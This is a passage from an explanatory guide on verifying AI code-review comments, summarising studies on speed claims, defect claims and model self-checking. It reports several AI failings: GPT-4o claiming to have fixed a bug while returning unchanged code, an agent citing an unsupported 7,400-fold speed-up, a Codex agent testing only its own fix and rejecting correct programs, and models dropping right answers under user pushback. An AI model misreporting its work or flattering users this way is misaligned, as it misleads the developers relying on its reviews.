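The formula assumes that noise is bell-shaped, but real timings often include a few very slow runs. For unstable results, pyperf's *Analyze benchmark results* suggests using the median (the middle value), which these outliers barely affect. Le and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one version's timings tend to rank below the other's and doesn't assume a bell shape. They follow a common recommendation of at least 30 runs. *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout, 2007), which pyperf's documentation lists, covers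 the statistics in full.

### How good models' advice about speed is

Few comments would need timing if models were nearly always right about speed, but nobody seems to have measured how often speed claims in review comments are true. The closest evidence comes from researchers who asked models to speed up existing code and then timed the changes.

Yi, Gay and Leitner (2026), in *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, collected 65 code changes that had sped up four Java projects, including the messaging system Kafka. The developers who made the changes had written a benchmark for each one, and the researchers kept only changes whose benefit they could reproduce. They gave the original code to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, using four prompts and three attempts per prompt. Between 57% and 67% of each model's proposed changes compiled and passed the project's tests.

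Most of the working patches made the code faster, but the developers' changes were usually better. When a model received only the code and a request to make it faster, 59% of its patches addressed something other than the problem the developers had fixed. When the prompt described the problem, 5% did. Patches that missed the problem had a median speed-up of 1%, while those that took the developers' approach made the code 2.27 times as fast.

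The code-only prompt is the closest to a typical review, where the model has no measurements. Yi and colleagues publish one representative result per task for Gemini. With this prompt, Gemini produced a working patch for 40 tasks. In 24 of the 40, the patch made the code slower or sped it up by less than 10%. The developers had sped up the code by about 10% or more in 22 of those 24.

Individual results varied widely. In Netty, a library for network programs, DeepSeek-R1 misdiagnosed a problem, and one of its patches slowed the code to about a third of its original speed. In Kafka, Gemini found a way to avoid a lock (a mechanism that makes parts of a program wait for one another) and made the code 8.81 times as fast, compared with 1.28 times for the developers' own change.

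Those models date from 2025. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, as agents that could run and time the code. The agents had to speed up 498 slow workloads by changing widely used Python libraries. Claude's patches beat the human expert's on 43% of tasks, and GPT-5.2's did so on 52%. Very few patches made the code slower, but 9% of Claude's and 11% of GPT-5.2's failed tests.

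Claude's overall score was the highest of the 15 models, but it was only 0.225 times the expert speed-up. The study uses a harmonic mean, in which a few very low scores outweigh many high ones. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.25. The overall score therefore shows that models sometimes fall far short of the expert, but it doesn't show that their typical patch achieves a quarter of the expert's gain.

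Models seem to fall short mainly because they edit the wrong functions. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the models never edited. A model's claim about one line may therefore be accurate even though that line has little effect on the program's speed, which is another reason to run a profiler first.

Some performance advice comes with evidence, which makes it easier to judge. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance-related pull requests by AI agents with 1,130 by people, up to June 2026. About four in five in each group gave some support for their claims, but only about half of those, or roughly 42% of all pull requests in each group, included a performance figure. Agents used benchmarks less often than people (46.1% against 57.2%) and more often argued from the code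 alone.

Even a precise figure may be unsupported. The pilot for that research, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), mentions an agent that reported a 7,400-fold speed-up but supplied no benchmark code. Anyone who receives a comment that cites a figure can reasonably ask for the code, input and library version that produced it.

### How fast models' own code is

Other studies time code that models write from scratch. Their results are weaker evidence about review comments, because a model can write fast code and still give a false reason why the code is fast.

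Le and colleagues re-examined four benchmarks, with 1,538 Python tasks in total, in which each task has a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated most of the supposedly faster solutions in the largest benchmark, which has 1,000 tasks. The researchers ran both versions of every task 30 times, and the supposedly faster version was significantly faster in only 94 tasks (6.11%).

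To find out why, they read 308 of the other tasks. In 84, the changes shouldn't affect speed, such as giving variables shorter names. In 15, the two solutions were identical. The remaining 209 contained changes that could plausibly help, but the test inputs were too small to show it. For example, one solution reduced the number of steps from about n³ to n², but the longest list in its tests had six numbers.

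With the original inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions were significantly faster than the standard ones in 150 tasks. Two other models then each generated larger inputs to put more load on the code, and the number rose to 680 with one model's inputs and 698 with the other's. Low scores on the original benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that models can't write fast code.

PerfArena, from November 2026, tests the newest models. Rua and colleagues asked 13 models to solve 99 LeetCode exercises and write 10 longer programs, in seven languages including PHP and Python. They timed 9,455 correct solutions and compared each one only with other solutions to the same problem in the same language.

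GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest code overall. On problems that both it and a given other model solved, the other model's code took 1.14 to 1.61 times as long on the exercises and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the longer programs, depending on the model. The ranking varied by language, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first in PHP and Python on the exercises. Twelve of the 13 models solved more than 90% of the exercises, so a model that nearly always writes correct code may still write slow code.

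Even GPT-6 Astra's solutions to the exercises took on average 1.73 times as long to run as the fastest correct solution found by any of the 13 models. Model-written code can therefore often be made faster, and when a review comment recommends a faster version, that version is worth timing before the comment is dismissed.

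## Running a test to check a claimed bug

One run on the right input can often settle whether a claimed bug is real, whereas a speed claim may need many careful measurements. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten AI agents reviewed one suspected flaw, which would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the library reacted to malformed ones. All ten agreed that the flaw was real, but one test showed that it didn't exist.

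### The procedure

1. Find the failing input. If the comment doesn't name one, ask for exact values. "This may fail in edge cases" gives a reader nothing to run.
2. Write down the expected result before running anything, and take it from the requirement (the specification, documentation or bug report that describes what the code should do). The comment's idea of the right answer may be the mistake. If the requirement doesn't cover the input, somebody has to decide what should happen, and no test can do that.
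3. Run the original code, unchanged, on that input.
4. Run the proposed fix on the same input, and then on the project's existing tests.
5. If the bug is real, add the test to the project, so that a later change can't bring the bug back unnoticed.

| Original code | Proposed fix | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | Expected result | The bug is real, and the fix works for this input. |
| Wrong result | Wrong result | Either the fix is inadequate or the expected result is wrong. Reread the requirement. |
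| Expected result | Expected result | The original code doesn't have the bug on this input. |
| Expected result | Wrong result | The claim is false for this input, and the fix would add a bug. |

When both versions give the same wrong result, it's worth checking whether they differ at all. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes a case where GPT-4o confidently reported fixing a bug but returned the code unchanged.

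### A true claim

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, opens with a good example of a useful review. The function comes from QuixBugs, a collection of small programs with known bugs, and should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
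```

Here `a % b` is the remainder after dividing a by b. Claude Haiku rejected the function and named a failing input, gcd(35, 21). Since 35 is 5 × 7 and 21 is 3 × 7, the expected result is 7.

The original code turns gcd(35, 21) into gcd(14, 21). The remainder of 14 divided by 21 is 14, so the next call is gcd(14, 21) again, and so on until Python stops the program with an error. Claude's fix changed the last line to `return gcd(b, a % b)`. The calls are then gcd(21, 14), gcd(14, 7) and gcd(7, 0), which returns 7. The bug is real, and this test is worth keeping:

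```python
def test_gcd():
    assert gcd(35, 21) == 7
```

An `assert` line stops the test with an error if its condition is false. The test should fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code, because a test that nobody has seen fail may not be testing anything.

### A false claim

Now consider a constructed comment on a function that should add up all the prices in a list:

```python
def total(prices):
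    result = 0
    for i in range(len(prices)):
        result += prices[i]
    return result
```

> range(len(prices)) stops before the last price, so the total is too low. Use range(len(prices) + 1).

The comment gives no example input, but it claims that the function always misses the last price, so any list with a nonzero last price can test it. For [10, 20, 30], the required result is 60, and the original code returns 60. The proposed fix raises an IndexError because it tries to read a fourth price.

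The comment is based on the fact that range(3) stops before 3. But Python numbers list items from 0, so positions 0, 1 and 2 are all three prices. The claim is about every list, so one run that contradicts it is enough to refute it.

### How often models reject correct code

Controlled experiments give some idea of how often untested defect claims are false. They use programs that researchers have already labelled correct or buggy, whereas the field studies depend on developers' replies. A false rejection is a verdict that correct code is buggy, and a false acceptance is a verdict that buggy code is correct.

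Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, short Python programs from three benchmarks, each in a correct and a buggy version. The models saw the written requirement and the code but couldn't run anything. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a fix.

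Prompts that asked for more made the models reject more correct code. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on one benchmark rose from 35.9% with the shortest prompt to 87.9% with the longest. Farrag averaged the published results across all five models and found that the false rejection rate rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while the false acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by the main reason given. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% were claims of a mistake at a boundary, like the comment on total(), and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the requirement. Asking for a failing input and checking the expected result against the requirement would expose many of these false claims.

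In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. He used the original prompts and programs and added Java translations of one benchmark. He also checked the labels, which changed the results substantially.

| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
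| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked against stronger tests, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, labels corrected further | 3.7% | 5.9% |

With the original labels and scoring, the newer models rejected about a third as many programs as the older ones. Settings and access routes also changed, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. In both studies, the longer prompt led to around 1.4 times as many false rejections. Stronger models also seem to do better. On the labels in the third row, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs with the longest prompt, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

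The newer models accepted only about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt. The longer prompt led to more false rejections, but it also produced useful fixes. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews, or 85.1% where the tests were strongest.

A reviewer's rejections are also less trustworthy on a project whose code is usually correct. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, the corrected rates imply that about 35% of the rejections with the longer prompt are of correct code. If 30 are buggy, about 12% are.

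### Rejections that turned out to be right

Farrag's audit found that one of the benchmarks, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), never ran its own tests. The test files had this general form:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(35, 21) == 7
```

The test code defines a function called check, but its assertions run only if something calls check, and nothing did. Any program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 "correct" programs and 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the "correct" programs passed and none of the buggy ones did. Trying the tests on a program known to be wrong would have revealed the problem.

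The 533 programs labelled correct also included only 91 distinct ones, so a wrong label could count against a model several times. Eight of the 91 failed stronger tests, and those eight appeared 46 times. Of the 528 distinct programs labelled buggy, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, although the prompts told the models to ignore indentation. With the indentation repaired, 28 of these were apparently correct, so a model that followed its instructions and accepted them would have been marked wrong.

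Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed these checks, which produced the rates of 10.6% and 16.0%. He then looked at the 135 remaining "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. Of these, 77 had a defect, 29 had ambiguous requirements, and he found nothing wrong with 23. The other six kept their earlier classification.

More than half of the programs that the models seemed to have wrongly rejected were therefore faulty. In 39 of the 77, this check was the first to find the defect, and a model had already named it in 29 of those. Many of the defects affected only unusual inputs. For example, some Java translations gave wrong answers when a number grew too large for its type.

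The corrected rates of 3.7% and 5.9% may be slightly too low, because Farrag checked most closely the programs that models had rejected. Faulty programs that every model accepted could remain among the "correct" ones and make the models look more accurate than they are. The rates also depend on what counts as a defect, and they rise to 5.0% and 8.7% if programs that fail only at a numeric limit count as correct.

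### Hardware reviews

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports a similar experiment on circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Twelve models each reviewed 114 correct modules and 114 buggy ones without running them. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Eleven of the twelve accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

In one false rejection, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed with 98% confidence that a calculation would lose all but its lowest four bits. The inputs had four bits, but the result was assigned to an eight-bit destination, so Verilog's rules widen the calculation to eight bits. Running the module in a simulator, a program that imitates the circuit, would have shown the full result.

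A failing test doesn't prove that the comment gave the right reason. In another module, the reset signal took effect immediately when it should have waited for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module but identified a legal line as the fault, and neither review mentioned the reset. A test of the reset would have confirmed that the module was faulty, but changing the line they identified would not have repaired it. This is one reason to test the proposed fix as well as the original code.

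Tests can also fail when the code is right. Mahmud began with 120 pairs and found six in which the "buggy" module did the same job as the correct one. These modules failed only because of how the simulator handled timing and starting values. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs the models appeared to have missed.

Some models' results changed greatly depending on whether they gave the verdict or the reasoning first. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of correct modules when it had to give its verdict first, but only 19.3% when it had to trace the circuit's behaviour first. Tracing first also raised its false acceptances from 1.8% to 8.8%. Someone asking a model for a failing input could reasonably ask it to work through the input before giving a verdict.

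### Showing a reviewer what the code returned

Farrag ran the examples in each requirement and added the results to the longer prompt to see whether they would stop a model from rejecting correct code. For each example, the prompt included the program's output, the expected output, and whether the two matched.

The false rejection rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.7), to 14.4%. That was still higher than the 10.6% for a bare verdict without any results. On the corrected labels, the rate fell by 0.4 points, and the interval included zero.

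This is less surprising given the audit's finding that many of the rejections concerned unusual inputs, since examples in a requirement usually show ordinary ones. Showing a model that the program handles 2 and 3 provides little evidence against a suspected failure on very large numbers.

### The fix-guided filter

Jin and Chen proposed a way to run the procedure automatically. Their fix-guided filter uses the reviewer's own fix to decide whether to reverse a rejection:

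1. The filter acts only if the reviewer rejects a program and supplies a fix.
2. It runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests, and on extra inputs that a model generates from the requirement.
3. If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix seems unnecessary, so the filter changes the rejection to an acceptance.
4. If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also changes the rejection to an acceptance.
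5. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
6. If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests alone and asks the reviewer to judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that doesn't resolve the case, the rejection stands.

Given suitable tests, the filter would keep the rejection of gcd() and reverse the rejection of total().

| False rejection | Jin and Chen, before | Jin and Chen, after | Farrag, before | Farrag, after |
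|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 18.0% | 12.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 9.7% |

In the original study, the filter more than halved false rejection on every benchmark. In Farrag's repeat, which used the Python programs and ran the MBPP assertions, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections, or 32%. In 39 of the 62, the fix and the original program gave the same outputs. In the other 23, the fix failed where the original program didn't.

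Many of the other rejections that the filter left standing were justified. In 82 cases, the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases. Of those 64, it supported the fix's output in 57 and the "correct" program's in two. On programs that Farrag had not found to be faulty, the filter reversed 30 of 58 rejections.

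Step 4 is the weakest part of the filter. A bad fix doesn't show that the original code is right, because a reviewer can find a real bug and repair it badly. If the tests also miss the bug, the filter will approve faulty code. In Farrag's experiment, the filter wrongly reversed 11 rejections of buggy programs, which raised the false acceptance rate from 0.8% to 1.2%. When he left the MBPP assertions uncalled, as in the original study, it wrongly reversed 19.

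The filter worked about as well with only the examples printed in the requirements as with the benchmarks' hidden tests. That is encouraging for real projects, which don't have hidden tests, but many real requirements contain no runnable examples.

The system in *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) scores a criticism before and after a repair of the claimed defect, and again after an unrelated change. The score should fall after the repair and stay the same after the unrelated change. The system distinguished faulty code from its repaired version in 77% of matched pairs. The same comparison is useful when testing by hand. If an unrelated edit also makes a failing test pass, the test is probably not detecting the bug described in the comment.

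### Fixes that break correct code

A false defect claim can do more damage than a false speed claim, because acting on it may change what the program does. Farrag ran 406 fixes that models had proposed for programs labelled correct. Of these, 50 failed the tests and 21 didn't run (17.5% in total). When he excluded programs later shown to be faulty, the share rose to 28.9% (35 of 121).

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar with two older models. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the 164 reference solutions from HumanEval and asked for a verdict and a corrected version, or the same code if nothing needed changing. When the models had the problem description, 10.0% of the programs GPT-4o returned and 12.4% of Gemini's failed the tests. Without the description, the failure rate reached 24.8%, probably because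 the models had to guess what the code was for.

These percentages are shares of all the programs, whereas Farrag's are shares of the fixes to rejected programs. GPT-4o wrongly rejected about 58% of the reference solutions even with the description, so most of its unnecessary fixes must have passed the tests. Formatting also caused some of the failures, because Cihan and colleagues counted code with indentation or format errors as incorrect. About 5% of all the code in the study had such errors.

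Passing a false comment straight to a coding agent is risky. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely told agents that their finished, correct work was faulty, and the agents damaged it in up to 60% of runs. The experiment was deliberately hard because the agents could not check the accusation. A programmer who runs the test first can give the agent a failing input if there is one, and otherwise not send the comment.

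### An agent that tested the wrong program

Farrag also gave 300 HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent using GPT-6.2 Astra, and allowed it to run Python. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, but it rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, or 18.2%. The six models without tools rejected 8.8% on average.

Judging from the session logs, running code probably didn't help because the agent almost never ran the program it was reviewing. It used commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of them, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. In two, its attempts to run a program failed, and in one, it ran the program under review. All 171 of these reviews ended in a rejection.

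The agent skipped step 3 of the procedure. A fix that returns the right answer doesn't prove there was a bug, because the original code may have returned the right answer too. If a review comment mentions a test the model ran, it's worth checking whether the model ran it on the original code, the fixed code or both.

The comparison doesn't show that permission to run code makes reviewers worse, because the agent used a different model from the other six. GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, rejected 16.8% of the same correct programs without any tools. Some of the 26 rejected programs may also have been faulty, because this count uses the labels from before the final corrections.

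### What a test can't settle

A test is reliable only if its author understood the requirement. In one MBPP task, the program must find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The task's example gives 4 for an input of 5, but the factorial of 4 (1 × 2 × 3 × 4) is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The right answer is 5. If a programmer copied the example into a test, a program that wrongly returned 4 would pass and a correct one would fail.

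If a model writes both the comment and the test, both can easily contain the same misunderstanding. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) warns that a model-written test can print "BUG FOUND" because its own check is wrong. The main protection is to work out the expected result from the requirement, without relying on the comment or the test.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found that for 26 of the 230 Java problems in a benchmark, a function that was empty or just returned a fixed value such as 0 passed every test. A project's tests may be equally weak around the line under review, so "all tests pass" is a poor answer to a comment that names a specific failure.

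Passing a few examples also doesn't refute a claim about rare inputs. Consider this Java function, which should return the average of two whole numbers, rounded toward zero:

```java
static int average(int a, int b) {
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

The function returns 3 when a is 2 and b is 4, and it will pass almost any test a person would think of first. But a Java int can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647. If a and b are both 2,000,000,000, their sum wraps around to a negative number, and the function returns −147,483,648. A comment that warns about large values is right about the function, no matter how many tests with small values pass. Whether such large values can occur is a separate code claim, as with null in the sizeof() loop.

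Testing random inputs is a slow way to find a rare failure. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, 100 random inputs have a 99% chance of missing it, and it takes about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. It's much better to start with the input that the comment names. If the comment's author can't name an input that causes the claimed rare failure, a few passing tests don't refute the claim, but it remains unproven.

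## Asking a model to check the comment

Looking up a function, timing it or writing a test takes work, so a programmer may instead ask a model whether the comment is right. The programmer can ask the model that wrote the comment if it is sure, ask a different model, or give a model some evidence and ask whether the evidence supports the comment. Asking the original model if it is sure is the quickest option but the least informative.

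### Asking the same model if it is sure

Replying "Are you sure?" to the comment on sizeof() gives the model no new information about PHP. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that asking models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback can make them less accurate. Zhang (2026) tested this more widely in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, using 29 open-weight models. Each model answered a question, was shown its answer and told to reconsider it, and then answered again. The second answers were less accurate than the first in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

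Llama-3.1-70B's results on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages show what a changed answer is worth.

| First answer | Kept | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Right (2,921) | 2,762 | 159 |
| Wrong (349) | 227 | 122 |

Llama changed 281 answers, of which 159 (57%) had been right, so anyone who took a change as proof that the first answer was wrong would have been mistaken more often than not. The answers that Llama kept were only slightly more likely to be right than its first answers overall (92% compared with 89%).

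Zhang also tried five ways of asking on 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. A neutral request lowered it the least, and forceful instructions to switch changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Asking a model to reconsider can help when it has work to redo. On arithmetic problems, a second attempt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, from 17% to 43%, although the model also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. But a model that didn't learn in training whether sizeof() is an alias can't find out by reconsidering.

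### Models that give way

"Are you sure?" also suggests that the user disagrees. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises the early research on this. In 2023, Laban and colleagues found that the question alone made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. The same year, Sharma and colleagues traced such changes, which researchers call sycophancy, to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones.

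Newer models still do this, but they differ greatly. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback from the user, and asked for the answer again. They compared each replay with the same replay without the pushback, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway.

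On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when a user fairly confidently stated the opposite opinion than when the user didn't push back. Mildly disputing the answer without stating an opinion raised the rate by only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild dispute had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13 for the stated opinion. Neither kind of pushback had an effect on Claude Opus 5. A model that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore still change it when told "I think sizeof() is just as fast".

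Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, mainly because it redid the calculation in writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers about 17 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any work. In one case, Haiku had correctly traced a program through 54 rounds. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value.

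So on these problems, a retraction from Sonnet 4.6 was a good reason to doubt its first answer, while a retraction from Haiku 4.5 was, if anything, a reason to believe Haiku's. A programmer who gets a retraction about a PHP function can't tell which kind it is, so the retraction alone isn't evidence. If the model gives a new reason, such as a line in the manual, that reason is worth checking.

Models also give way to bad arguments, so pushing back with an argument doesn't solve the problem. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), researchers showed seven models arguments for wrong options after the models had answered multiple-choice questions correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. The rate rose by 7 points on average when the researchers told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier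 session. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that rebuttals with citations turned more right answers into wrong ones than the other kinds of rebuttal it tested.

### Models that hold firm

A model may repeat its claim because the claim is already in the conversation. Huang and Zhang showed this by taking an answer that a model rarely gave and inserting it into the conversation as if the model had just given it. Without any pushback, the model returned to its usual answer only about half as often as fresh attempts at the question would predict. When the inserted answer included a written explanation, the model did so only about 40% as often as predicted. Review comments usually include an explanation, so a model that sees its own comment again may be similarly likely to repeat it.

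Detailed working can make a mistake harder to correct in the same way. In one test on Sonnet 4.6, Huang and Zhang planted a wrong answer with a full calculation that contained one error. The user's objection had an effect 29 to 41 points smaller than when the same wrong answer appeared without the calculation.

Developers can also train models to hold firm, so a model's firmness is a poor sign that it knows the answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that such training can make a model worse at accepting real evidence. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) compared seven assistants and found that an assistant's willingness to change its answers did not by itself mean it changed the right ones.

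It is better to ask the question in a new conversation, without the comment, so that the earlier claim doesn't influence the model's answer. The question also shouldn't reveal which answer the programmer expects, as in "In PHP 8.4, what is the difference between sizeof() and count()?" If the new answer contradicts the comment, the claim needs looking up, but agreement doesn't prove the claim true.

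### More effort or a different model

A different model has no earlier answer to stay consistent with, and it may have learned different things. But a team could instead spend the money on more work by the same model. Many recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason and check before answering.

Shen, Zhang and Wang compared these choices in November 2026 in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework, at low, medium and high effort. AI agents had written the changes. All 90 had passed the project's usual tests, but the researchers counted 55 as faulty, nearly all because they failed stronger tests. The models could read the project and run code, but they had no internet access. The table gives the results in the order low / medium / high.

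| Reviewer | Faulty changes accepted, of 55 | Correct changes rejected, of 35 | Cost per review in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 4.4 / 9.5 / 12.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 2.3 / 2.7 / 4.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.8 |

Every model accepted fewer faulty changes at high effort than at low. Opus made nearly all of its improvement between low and medium, while Haiku and Sonnet kept improving up to high. Even at the best setting, the model accepted 25 of the 55 faulty changes.

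A second model can catch faulty changes that the first misses. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 faulty changes and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, with 22 in common. A team that used both and rejected any change that either model rejected would catch 34. Raising Opus to high effort instead would catch 30 and cost 12.0 cents, compared with 10.2 for the pair. But the pair would also reject between four and six correct changes, while Opus alone rejected two.

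Both models missed 21 of the 55 faults, compared with about 13 if they had missed faults independently. Some of this overlap is to be expected, since subtle faults are harder for any reviewer, but it means that acceptance by a second model adds less assurance than it seems to.

Shen and colleagues' labels may overstate how many faults the reviewers missed. For 32 of the 55 faulty changes, the original request may not have required what the stronger test checked, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of them. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a faulty change, the reviewer had described the fault. All three models come from one company, and the comparison of them was exploratory. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that uses AI review in this way.

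### Models from different companies

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by models from different companies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session.

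Whether the review helps at all can depend on the second model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports the results of having models revise each other's programs.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

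Claude's programs were significantly worse after GPT-5.5 reviewed them. A programmer who asks a weaker model for a second opinion may replace a true claim with a false one.

### When models share a mistake

Two models that agree may both be wrong. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmarks, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more alike among larger and more accurate models.

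*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures shared errors in a panel of nine models that judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The paper estimates that the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share errors even with a different kind of model built specifically for making judgements.

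The average correlation between two judges' errors on the nine-model panel was 0.39. Suppose that two models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions about aliases wrongly. If p is that error rate and r is the correlation, the chance that both are wrong about the same question is:

```
p² + r × p × (1 − p)
```

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 1% when their errors are independent (r = 0) and about 4.5% when r = 0.39. Agreement still makes an error less likely, but by a factor of about two instead of ten.

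None of these studies tested claims about libraries, where the correlation could easily be higher or lower. The two reviewers that told a project to replace Java 21 with Java 25 ran on models from different companies. Different models seem especially likely to repeat the same popular myths about speed, because companies train them on much of the same public text. Disagreement between two models is more useful than agreement, because it means at least one of them is wrong and the claim needs looking up.

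### Giving the model the diff

The remaining option is to show a model some evidence and ask whether the evidence supports the comment. *HalluJudge*, which Tantithamthavorn and colleagues built for the software company Atlassian's AI reviewer, checks each claim in the comment against the diff and rejects the whole comment if any claim lacks full support. The model returns a short explanation and a score from 0 (the diff supports every claim) to 4 (the diff supports nothing or contradicts the comment).

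The researchers tried four prompts, each with two models. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Prompt | What the model has to do | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Score the comment, using a definition and a scoring guide | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Few-shot | The same, after seeing one example of each score | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Multi-step | Trace each claim to lines of the diff, then look for conflicts and missing context | 0.79 | 0.74 |
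| Tree of thoughts | Argue that the comment is supported, argue that it isn't, match claims to lines, consider what would need outside information, then weigh the results | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The prompts were tested on 143 comments that AI reviewers had written on 97 pull requests at Atlassian. Human annotators judged 32 of the comments (22%) to be ungrounded. The tree-of-thoughts prompt with Gemini 3 did best, with precision, recall and F1 all at 0.85. Averaging the scores from all four prompts did slightly worse than tree of thoughts alone.

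The direct prompt cost $0.009 per comment with Gemini 3, and tree of thoughts cost about half a cent more. The paper's abstract gives the $0.009 alongside the 0.85, which came from a different prompt. Atlassian's reviewer writes more than 40,000 comments a month, so checking them all would cost roughly $360 with the direct prompt or $560 with tree of thoughts.

Taken at face value, a recall of 0.85 means the judge caught about 27 of the 32 ungrounded comments. A precision of 0.85 means it flagged about 32 comments, so removing the flagged comments would also remove about 5 of the 111 good ones.

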